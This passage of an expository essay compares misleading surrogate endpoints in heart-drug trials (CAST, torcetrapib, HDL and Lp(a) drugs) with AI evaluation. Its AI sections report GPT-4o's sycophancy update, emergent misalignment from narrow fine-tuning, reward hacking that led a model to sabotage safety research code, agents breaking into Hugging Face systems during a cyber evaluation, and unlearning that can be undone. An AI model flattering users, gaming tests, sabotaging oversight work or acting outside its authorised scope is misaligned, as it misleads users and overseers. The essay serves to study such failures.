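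The ischaemia explanation has some further support. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in CAST patients who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, but by only 1.7 in those who had had a Q-wave heart attack. It presents this as evidence that the drugs interact with ischaemia rather than with old scar tissue. But this comparison and Greenberg's were both made after the result was known, and with only 89 deaths in the trial, each subgroup had few. Fatal rhythms also don't explain all the deaths. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after another heart attack, compared with three on placebo.

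CAST could not show whether suppressing extra beats did any good by itself, because the death count could be the same either way. Suppression may have prevented a few deaths while the drugs caused many more, or the extra beats may have been only a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did nothing.

The investigators continued with only moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. They chose patients at higher risk and added a placebo group to the run-in. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they stopped the trial early because too many patients died of heart causes in their first two weeks on the drug, and a long-term benefit looked unlikely. In the first trial, anyone who died in those weeks would have died before randomisation, so the death would not have counted against the drug. The comparison of 63 deaths with 26 may therefore understate the harm of starting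 treatment.

Older rhythm drugs had similar problems. Fleming and DeMets cite a meta-analysis of six trials of quinidine, which doctors used to keep patients in a normal rhythm after treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. After a year, 50% of patients on quinidine were still in a normal rhythm, compared with 25% of those not taking it, but 2.9% of the quinidine group died, compared with 0.8% of the others. In another meta-analysis, lidocaine cut the risk of a dangerous fast rhythm by a third but raised the death rate by a third.

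Heart failure drugs failed in the same way. Milrinone improved the heart's output and let patients exercise for longer, but in a later trial 29% of those taking it died, compared with 23% on placebo. Fleming and DeMets point out that being able to exercise more is itself a benefit to patients. Such a drug might be a reasonable choice for someone who knew about the added risk of death, but only a trial that counted deaths could measure that risk.

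### Torcetrapib and ILLUMINATE

Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles to low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles. People with high HDL cholesterol and low LDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and blocking CETP raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) traces interest in blocking CETP to the discovery in 1990 of people in Japan who had no detectable CETP, very high HDL cholesterol and somewhat low LDL cholesterol.

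The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25% in the patients on torcetrapib. But the trial ended early because 93 of these patients had died, compared with 59 of the others, a hazard ratio of 1.58. Major cardiovascular events (heart attack, stroke, a hospital stay for unstable angina or death from coronary disease) affected 6.2% of patients on torcetrapib and 5.0% of the others, a hazard ratio of 1.25.

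The increase in the death rate was much smaller than in CAST. About 1.2% of patients taking torcetrapib died, compared with 0.8% of those not taking it, a difference that a trial of 2,000 patients could easily have missed.

Unlike the rhythm drugs, torcetrapib also produced a visible warning sign. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, rose by 5.4 mm Hg on average. Blood potassium fell, while sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. These changes are consistent with the effects of aldosterone, a hormone that raises blood pressure by making the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium.

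Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in smaller trials that used artery scans as their surrogate. Armitage and colleagues describe two of them, RADIANCE 1 and RADIANCE 2, which measured the thickness of neck artery walls in 900 and 752 patients. The drug raised systolic pressure by 2.8 mm Hg in the first and 5.4 mm Hg in the second, without improving the main measures of the arteries. Both trials ran while ILLUMINATE was under way, but their results appeared only after it had closed.

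A third trial, ILLUSTRATE, also recorded more high blood pressure. It found no overall benefit, but according to *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function*, the fatty deposits in patients' arteries shrank more in those whose HDL rose most. Someone who looked only at those patients might have concluded that raising HDL was working.

The rise in HDL suggested benefit, while the rise in blood pressure, a surrogate with a better record, suggested harm. Fleming and DeMets quote an estimate, from studies comparing people, that each 1 mm Hg reduction in blood pressure goes with 5% fewer cardiovascular deaths. If the same relationship holds for increases, a rise of 5.4 mm Hg would mean about 30% more deaths. That estimate is high, and comparisons between people can mislead about blood pressure just as they can about HDL. But if a 72% rise in HDL had protected patients as much as many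 people expected, the benefit might have seemed to outweigh even a 30% increase.

### Why ILLUMINATE could not identify the cause

The extra deaths had two possible sources. Torcetrapib might have acted on something other than CETP, which pharmacologists call an off-target effect. Or blocking CETP might itself be harmful, for instance by producing HDL particles that work poorly. Either would count as an off-pathway effect here, because the harm would not show up in the cholesterol readings. The distinction mattered to companies developing other CETP inhibitors, since a more selective drug could avoid the first problem but not the second.

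Every patient on torcetrapib was exposed to both CETP inhibition and the drug's other effects, so comparing them with patients on atorvastatin alone could not separate the harm from each. The investigators therefore looked within the torcetrapib group, where patients whose potassium fell, or whose bicarbonate rose, by more than the median were more likely to die. This points towards aldosterone, but these changes were not randomly assigned. Those patients may have had more of the drug in their blood, in which case it probably also blocked their CETP more strongly. The investigators concluded that they had evidence of an off-target effect but could not rule out harm from inhibiting CETP.

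*High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical review of the HDL hypothesis, notes that torcetrapib also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP to block. The rise was therefore off-target, but this does not prove that it caused the deaths. The review argues that it probably did not, because the LDL reduction should have cut deaths by about 25% and the HDL increase by about 75%, so an off-target effect would have had to be enormous to cancel both.

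That argument assumes that raising HDL has the predicted benefit. If the same two percentages applied to cardiovascular events, the change in LDL would have cut the rate by 25% and the change in HDL by 75%, leaving about 0.19 of the usual rate. The observed hazard ratio was 1.25, so the off-pathway harm would have had to multiply the rate by almost seven. If only the LDL benefit was real, the factor would be about 1.7, and if neither was, it would be 1.25. The implausibility of a sevenfold harm is therefore a better reason to doubt that raising HDL protects the heart than to doubt that torcetrapib had an off-target effect. Later drugs of the same class would test this more directly.

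### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers also track some effects of a change and miss others. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

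Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts on areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI describes these as a proxy for how useful the model is to users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a developer gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and product use with those of users who keep the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

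None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

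OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The offline evaluations fit the pattern of CAST quite well. The update kept or improved the scores that OpenAI tracked but changed a behaviour that those scores did not cover. The A/B tests are a less exact match. If people give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them, sycophancy may have contributed to the good ratings. The medical equivalent would be a drug whose toxic effect also improved the cholesterol reading, a problem torcetrapib did not have.

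The testers' unease more closely resembles torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure. Each was a warning sign outside the main measures, and it was hard to know how much weight to give it against a large improvement in what everyone was watching. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will block a release over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

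The failure was also much easier to notice and undo than those in medicine. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations, while the patients in CAST had no such visible sign to report. Within two days of the rollout, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many people acted on bad advice or became more distressed, so the case shows that the scores missed a change in the model's behaviour, but not how much harm followed. An A/B test is a randomised trial, so it could in principle have measured some of that harm. For example, OpenAI could have asked people in both groups a few weeks later whether they regretted a decision they had discussed with the model. A test based on ratings over a few days would not detect such regret.

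### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on emergent misalignment isolate the untracked effects of training much more cleanly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

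Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect also appeared on a broader set of questions chosen in advance, but at a rate of about 6%, so the 20% figure depends on which questions were selected.

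The researchers also trained a model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself to cause misalignment. They trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model did not become misaligned either, so the difference seems to lie in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

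The insecure-code model still refused most directly harmful requests, and far more of them than a model fine-tuned to comply. A developer using an ordinary safety score based only on refusals would probably have missed much of the model's other bad behavior, such as answers that praised a dictator when the question was about dinner guests.

Later experiments found the effect with other kinds of training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% in some models in an extended version of their work, published in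 *Nature* in January 2026.

These experiments have an advantage over any drug trial because the researchers have an exact copy of the model from before the training and can put the same questions to both copies as often as they like. The two copies were identical before the training, so no earlier difference between them, such as background health in patients, can explain the result. The experiments give stronger evidence that training on one thing can change another than OpenAI could get from a product update that combined several changes.

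But the researchers meant to teach the models something bad, so the score that went up was hardly one a developer would want to raise. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a closer parallel to a drug that does its intended job in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training and rewarded it when its code passed automatic tests. A program could pass some of the tests without solving the task, for example by exiting early with a signal that everything had passed. Exploiting such flaws is called reward hacking.

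As the model learned to cheat, its reward rose and it became more misaligned on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked to help with code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misalignment remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also reduced the side effect without stopping the cheating. When the training instructions told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Reward alone therefore could not be used to tell which model was more misaligned, because two training runs could produce much the same gain in reward and very different side effects. Two drugs can likewise lower cholesterol equally but differ in their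 other effects.

The experiment is a good structural parallel to torcetrapib, but it provides little evidence of how often the problem arises in practice, because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks that they knew a model could cheat on and first gave the model information about how to cheat. The outcomes they measured afterwards were also test results. Sabotage in an experiment is closer to harm than a pass rate is, but nobody was hurt, so there is no figure like the 63 deaths in CAST to show how much real damage a given rise in misalignment would do.

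An off-pathway effect is easier to look for once its mechanism is known. After ILLUMINATE, developers of later CETP inhibitors checked blood pressure and aldosterone early. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI may have found a comparable mechanism for emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they identified a pattern of internal activity that became stronger when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned, and they found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the change. A developer could watch for that pattern during training, but this would not detect side effects that work in some other way.

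Capability tests score what AI agents are able to do, so they leave out harm that comes from agents acting outside their authorised scope. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation caused this kind of harm when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

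## Markers that predict the outcome without causing it

ILLUMINATE showed that torcetrapib was dangerous, but it could not show whether raising HDL cholesterol does any good. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, but that would be true even if HDL did nothing, if something else both raised their HDL and protected their hearts.

### How a shared cause makes a marker predictive

People with insulin resistance, whose bodies respond poorly to insulin, tend to have low HDL and more heart disease. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people are insulin-resistant and 20% of them will have a heart attack within ten years, compared with 5% of the other 500. Suppose also that HDL has no effect on heart attacks, but 400 of the insulin-resistant people have low HDL, compared with 100 of the others.

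Of the 500 people with low HDL, 80 + 5 = 85 (17%) will have a heart attack. Of the 500 with high HDL, 20 + 20 = 40 (8%) will. A doctor who measured only HDL would correctly conclude that patients with low HDL face about twice the risk. But a drug that raised everyone's HDL would leave the total at 125 heart attacks, because it would not make anyone less insulin-resistant.

In this invented population, researchers could find that HDL makes no difference by comparing people within each group of 500. Real studies try to do the same by adjusting for smoking, weight, diabetes and so on. But the adjustment is only as good as the measurements, and researchers can't adjust for a cause they don't know about.

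Better prediction doesn't solve this problem. AI models can now detect signs of heart disease in an electrocardiogram (ECG), and some researchers want to use such predictions as surrogates. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) works out when that would be valid. The model learns from untreated patients which readings are associated with later heart failure. Its predictions can show what a treatment did only if they meet a version of Prentice's criterion, which requires that the way the treatment alters the risk also show up in the ECG. A very accurate model might fail this criterion because it relies mostly on signs of a shared cause that the treatment doesn't affect.

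### The HDL trials after torcetrapib

Researchers ran large outcome trials of three more drugs that, like torcetrapib, block the protein CETP. Others tested niacin, a B vitamin that raises HDL at high doses. Together, these trials show what happens to patients when HDL rises by anywhere from a few points to more than 100%.

*High-density lipoprotein cholesterol and cardiovascular disease* (Gordon, Probstfield and colleagues, 1989) pooled four American studies and found that people with higher HDL had less coronary disease, by about 2% per mg/dL in men and 3% in women. The table uses the lower figure to estimate the benefit to expect in each trial, as if the association were causal. The last column gives the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group, with the range of values reasonably compatible with the data (the 95% confidence interval).

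| Drug and trial | Patients | Extra HDL on the drug | Predicted fall in events | Patients with events: drug, comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niacin, AIM-HIGH | 3,414 | About 4 mg/dL | 8% | 16.4%, 16.2% | 1.02 (0.87–1.21) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | About 12 mg/dL | 20% | 8.3%, 8.0% | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | About 58 mg/dL | 70% | 12.9%, 12.8% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
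| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | 43 mg/dL | 60% | 10.8%, 11.8% | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

*Niacin in Patients with Low HDL Cholesterol Levels Receiving Intensive Statin Therapy* (2011) reported the results of the AIM-HIGH trial. Doctors adjusted other drugs to keep LDL cholesterol in the same range in both groups, so that a difference in cardiovascular events would be hard to attribute to LDL. But HDL rose in the comparison group too. The remaining difference in HDL predicted a benefit of only 8%, which lies inside the confidence interval, so AIM-HIGH on its own is weak evidence against the idea that raising HDL prevents events.

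Dalcetrapib gave a better test because it hardly changed LDL. Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues (2012) reported in *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome* that the trial stopped early because a benefit had become very unlikely. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 7%, well below the predicted 20%.

The evacetrapib result was stranger because the drug also lowered LDL, which should have helped even if HDL is irrelevant. In *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues, 2017), the drug more than doubled HDL and cut LDL by 31%, yet patients taking it had as many events as those on placebo. The trial ended after a median of 26 months, perhaps too soon for the benefit to build up. The fall in LDL was probably also smaller than reported, since in the anacetrapib trial a common laboratory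 test measured a reduction of about 41%, while a more exact method measured 17%.

Anacetrapib is the only one of the four with a clear benefit. *Effects of Anacetrapib in Patients with Atherosclerotic Vascular Disease* (REVEAL Collaborative Group, 2017) reported 9% fewer major coronary events over about four years of follow-up. The drug doubled HDL, raising it by 43 mg/dL, and lowered non-HDL cholesterol (all cholesterol except HDL) by 0.44 mmol/L. A 2010 pooled analysis of statin trials by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration found about 22% fewer major vascular events for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL. If the same rate applies to non-HDL cholesterol, the expected reduction is 1 − 0.78^0.44, or about 10%. The fall in non-HDL cholesterol would then account for the whole benefit, with no contribution from the rise in HDL.

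These results also suggest that torcetrapib almost certainly killed people through some toxic effect of its own, not by blocking CETP. Evacetrapib and anacetrapib raised HDL even more than torcetrapib had, which means they blocked CETP at least as effectively, but neither raised the death rate. Blood pressure changed by less than 1 mm Hg in the dalcetrapib and anacetrapib trials. Without its toxicity, torcetrapib would probably have been another drug that greatly raised HDL but had little effect on patients.

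### Inherited variants as a natural experiment

Geneticists had reached a similar conclusion about HDL before the last two trials reported. Their method, Mendelian randomisation, relies on the fact that chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. Some people inherit a variant that gives them slightly higher HDL all their lives. Because the variant is not a result of their diet, income or health, comparing carriers with non-carriers is a little like comparing the two groups in a randomised trial. The calculation is a division:

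**slope = variant's effect on the outcome ÷ variant's effect on the marker**

For example, if a variant raises a marker by 5 units and lowers risk by 10%, the estimated effect is a reduction in risk of about 2% per unit of the marker. This estimate is correct only if the variant affects the outcome entirely through the marker. Geneticists call a violation of this condition pleiotropy, the counterpart of an off-pathway effect. The variant must also not be more common in a population whose risk differs for other reasons, such as ancestry.

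Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, studied a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. The roughly 2.6% of people who carry the variant have HDL about 5.5 mg/dL higher than non-carriers, but similar LDL and other risk factors. Based on the association between HDL and heart attacks in the population, Voight and colleagues expected carriers to have 13% fewer heart attacks. Among nearly 21,000 people who had had a heart attack and more than 95,000 who had not, carriers' odds of a heart attack were 0.99 times those of non-carriers (confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

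The study then combined 14 common variants that affect HDL into one score. In observational comparisons, people whose HDL was one standard deviation higher had 38% lower odds of a heart attack. The same increase due to these variants was associated with only 7% lower odds, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 26% higher. That range is compatible with a modest benefit but excludes a 38% reduction.

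The same method did detect an effect for LDL. A one-standard-deviation increase in LDL was associated with 54% higher odds of heart attack in ordinary comparisons and 113% higher odds when the increase was genetic. The method's failure to find an effect for HDL was therefore probably not due to a lack of sensitivity.

People born with less active CETP have slightly less heart disease, which encouraged the companies developing CETP inhibitors. But those people have lower LDL as well as higher HDL, so the variants can't isolate the effect of HDL. Ference, Kastelein and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Genetic Variants Related to CETP Inhibitors and Statins With Lipoprotein Levels and Cardiovascular Risk*, found that the lower risk tracked the number of LDL-like particles rather than the amount of cholesterol they carried. In people who also had variants that mimic a statin, CETP variants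 still lowered LDL cholesterol, but they reduced the number of particles much less and lowered risk less. This may be another reason evacetrapib disappointed, since nearly all the patients in its trial were taking statins.

### Obicetrapib and the switch to LDL

A fifth CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, is now moving toward use in patients based on a different marker, LDL. Its developer, NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), presents it as a drug for lowering LDL in people for whom existing drugs don't work well enough or cause too many side effects. In company data summarised in MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*, LDL was 41% lower after 12 weeks in patients who kept taking it.

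The European Commission gave obicetrapib its first approval anywhere in September 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). As a condition, the company must submit the final results of PREVAIL, a trial measuring deaths, heart attacks, strokes and procedures to reopen arteries in about 10,000 patients with cardiovascular disease.

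Nobody outside the trial's safety board will know for some time whether the drug prevents any of these. NewAmsterdam Pharma planned an interim analysis for the end of 2026, with a result in early 2027, and otherwise expects the trial to finish by the end of 2027. In an earlier one-year trial, BROADWAY, which the company finds encouraging, patients on the drug had 21% fewer events, but there were so few events overall that the confidence interval ran from 46% fewer to 15% more.

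LDL is a much better surrogate than HDL, and decades of statin trials and the genetic evidence support it. But evacetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, lowered LDL without helping patients. NewAmsterdam has changed PREVAIL's main measure to include all procedures to reopen arteries, rather than only urgent ones. This adds events and gives the trial more statistical power, but doctors have more discretion over a planned procedure than over a heart attack.

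### Pelacarsen

HDL had failed both the genetic test and the trials, but lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), had passed the genetic test very well. Lp(a) is an LDL-like particle with an extra protein, apolipoprotein(a), attached. A person's level depends mostly on their genes and changes little over a lifetime, and about one person in five has a high level.

Clarke, Peden and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Variants Associated with Lp(a) Lipoprotein Level and Coronary Disease*, studied two variants in the gene for apolipoprotein(a), a protein in Lp(a). Compared with people who had neither variant, people with one variant had about 1.5 times the odds of coronary disease, and people with two or more had about 2.6 times the odds. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for each person's Lp(a) level, as expected if the variants act only through Lp(a). Because the variants are in the gene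 for the marker's own protein, they have fewer other ways to affect the heart than the variants linked to most markers.

Pelacarsen is an antisense drug, a short strand of genetic material that binds to the cell's instructions for that protein, so the liver makes little of it. The Lp(a)HORIZON trial randomised 8,350 people to monthly injections of pelacarsen or placebo. All had high Lp(a) and either a previous heart attack or stroke or symptomatic disease in the arteries of their limbs. Cho, Nicholls and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2026, as *Pelacarsen and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with high lipoprotein(a)*.

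*Lp(a) HORIZON Shows Pelacarsen Lowers Lp(a) 78% But Not Cardiovascular Events* (Campbell, 2026) reports an analysis of 8,322 patients. After a year, Lp(a) had fallen by 78.4% on pelacarsen and 3.2% on placebo. Over a median of 4.7 years, 511 of 4,157 patients on the drug (12.3%) had a cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke or urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 503 of 4,165 on placebo (12.1%). The hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15. Deaths from any cause were also almost equal, at 5.7% and 5.9%.

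The interval is narrow enough to contradict a specific forecast. In *Association of LPA Variants With Risk of Coronary Disease and the Implications for Lipoprotein(a)-Lowering Therapies*, Burgess, Ference and colleagues (2018) estimated from genetic data that a drug would have to lower Lp(a) by about 100 mg/dL to give the same benefit as lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L, which reduces events by about 22% in statin trials. Lp(a) levels in the two Lp(a)HORIZON groups differed by 169 nmol/L after a year, or very roughly 70 to 85 mg/dL (the conversion varies because the particles differ in size). That difference implies 16% to 19% fewer events, but the trial rules out a reduction of more than 10%.

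Many patients stopped treatment early, which would dilute any benefit. Campbell reports that 35.1% of the pelacarsen group and 18.3% of the placebo group did so. If the drug group had missed a third of all its treatment, the forecast would fall to about 11% to 13%, still just outside the interval. Among patients whose treatment was uninterrupted, 11% on pelacarsen and 10.1% on placebo had events, according to BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026). That comparison is no longer fully randomised, since people who tolerate years of injections may differ from those who don't, but it shows no sign of a hidden benefit.

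### Rival explanations, and what each implies for causal evidence

KPBS's *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (2026) reports several explanations from cardiologists for the drug's failure. These explanations have quite different consequences for anyone who relies on causal evidence to choose a surrogate.

One explanation is that Lp(a) is only a marker for something else that causes heart attacks. The inherited variants would then have to raise the risk by another route, for instance through a neighbouring gene that is usually inherited with them. This would cast doubt on Mendelian randomisation in general, because a method that can go wrong with a variant in the gene for the marker's own protein can go wrong almost anywhere. But this explanation would have to account for why the excess risk in Clarke's study vanished after adjustment for Lp(a), and experts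 have not given up on the target. *Trial failures of Novartis, Novo Nordisk heart drugs leave experts guessing*, in The Straits Times, reports that the cardiologist Donald Lloyd-Jones would not abandon Lp(a) as a cause without much more data from other kinds of patients.

Treatment may instead have come too late. The patients were about 60 on average, and three-quarters had already had a heart attack. People who inherit low Lp(a) have had low levels since birth, whereas pelacarsen lowered patients' levels for five years after decades of damage. If so, the genetic studies were right that Lp(a) causes disease, but they did not test whether lowering it this late helps.

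This gap is large for LDL. *Effect of long-term exposure to lower low-density lipoprotein cholesterol beginning early in life on the risk of coronary heart disease* (Ference, Yoo and colleagues, 2012) estimated that being born with LDL 1 mmol/L lower cuts the risk by about 55%, more than twice what statins achieve in middle age. Burgess's forecast already allowed for late treatment by assuming that lowering Lp(a) recovers the same share of the lifelong benefit as lowering LDL does. Late treatment could therefore explain a result of zero only if the damage from Lp(a) were much harder to stop or reverse than the damage from LDL.

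Others think the trial admitted people whose Lp(a) was not high enough to matter, or that the drug did not lower it far enough. Either would mean the relation between Lp(a) and risk is not a straight line, so an average slope from genetic studies would be misleading at some levels. This explanation fits the data worst, though it would require the smallest revision of the genetic evidence. HealthDay (2026) reports that among patients who started at 90 mg/dL or more, 12.3% in each group had an event. The median level on pelacarsen was 64.4 nmol/L, and a 2022 consensus statement from the European Atherosclerosis Society classifies anything under 75 nmol/L as low. According to The Straits Times, patients with larger than average reductions did no better.

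In KSL's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors*, Steven Nissen, the trial's senior author, raises another possibility, that aggressive statin treatment may soften the risk from Lp(a) in patients like these, whose LDL was already well controlled. Most people in the genetic studies had no such treatment. If he is right, the slope geneticists measured was real but close to zero in the patients the trial enrolled.

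Lowering Lp(a) may instead have helped, with pelacarsen doing equal harm in some other way. Nothing in the safety results supports this. Serious adverse events were slightly less common on the drug, although flu-like reactions were much more common. As with torcetrapib, testing other drugs that lower the same marker could help identify the explanation. Olpasiran and lepodisiran, which work by a different mechanism, cut Lp(a) by more than 90%, and their trials include more people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. If these drugs work only in those people, that would suggest pelacarsen was given too late. If they also help patients who have already had heart attacks, pelacarsen more likely failed because it lowered Lp(a) less or because of some other fault in the drug. BioSpace reports that analysts at Leerink Partners cut their estimate of olpasiran's chance of success from 50% to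 20%.

The failure of a second drug with a persuasive rationale was reported at the same meeting. The drug, from Novo Nordisk, targeted IL-6, a protein involved in inflammation. The Straits Times reports that it reduced inflammation but not cardiovascular events. *What we can learn from “slam dunk” trials that failed* (Schwitzer, 2026) quotes a STAT article that blames unwarranted faith in genetics, which "was supposed to increase the odds of success".

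Genetic support does seem to increase a drug's odds of success. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared thousands of drug programmes and found that those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed. But most drug programmes fail, so even those with genetic support can easily fail, as pelacarsen did, and it was a mistake to treat its success as nearly certain.

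The HDL and Lp(a) cases also suggest that genetic evidence is more useful for rejecting a target than for confirming one. If a lifetime of higher HDL doesn't protect the heart, raising HDL for a few years late in life is very unlikely to. But lowering Lp(a) for a few years may well fail to protect people even if a lifetime of lower Lp(a) does.

Lp(a) is as good a predictor as it was before pelacarsen failed. People with high levels still have more heart attacks, and the trial's researchers urge everyone to have theirs measured, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). The benefit of measuring would come from steps such as lowering LDL, not from lowering Lp(a) itself. Karol Watson, a cardiologist at UCLA, called that argument "hogwash" in an interview reported by KSL, saying that doctors know of many other risk markers they don't measure because they can't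 treat them.

### Higher scores and greater danger in AI

People can also confuse prediction with treatment when they interpret evaluation scores. Models with higher scores can be more dangerous than models with lower scores even if lowering a model's score does not make it less dangerous. General capability, which grows as developers train larger models on more and better data, is an obvious candidate for the shared cause. It raises scores on tests of chemistry, coding and reading, and it also makes a model more useful to someone planning harm.

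Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how far general capability affects scores on tests that developers present as measures of safety. From the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks, they extracted the single dimension that explained most of the variation among the models, and used each model's position on it as a capability score. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score.

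Scores on many AI safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether it can predict common moral judgements. A developer could therefore train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and report progress on safety when no safety work had contributed to it. Some other benchmarks did not correlate strongly with capabilities, including tests of whether a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety training.

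The misattribution could hide an increase in harm. Suppose that greater capability makes a larger model score ten points higher on such a test and also makes it better at writing malicious software. The safety score would improve while the danger grew. A safety test that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, because a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine may harm fewer patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. But evaluators can't tell from the score how much of the improvement came from safety work and how much came from scale.

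*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), later work by some of the same researchers, scores honesty separately from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes about a question, then puts the model under pressure to state something else. A model is accurate if its belief is correct and honest if it states what it believes. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A test that only counted true answers would have mixed honesty with accuracy and shown steady improvement.

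Scores on capability benchmarks have remained correlated. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Burnham, 2025), from the research group Epoch AI, repeated the search for common dimensions with newer models and again found one dominant general factor. The second factor separated models that were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and vision, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Because one factor explains so much of the variation, almost any hard test will rank models roughly by danger if danger increases with general capability. But the ranking is little evidence of what would happen if a developer changed one score and left the rest alone.

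### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers have tried that with the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they removed sensitive items and asked about knowledge close to, or a precursor to, what an attacker would need. The benchmark is therefore a surrogate, and they named it a proxy. Ren and colleagues found that WMDP scores also have a strong positive correlation with general capability.

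Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method to lower the score. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. In one seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects fell by only one percentage point. Judged by these two scores, the method had removed the hazardous knowledge and little else.

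Other researchers then tested whether unlearning had removed the knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) restored most of the lost ability with little effort and without teaching the model the hazardous material again, so the ability must have remained in the model. Deeb and Roger (2024) found the same in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on facts that the recovery step had not covered.

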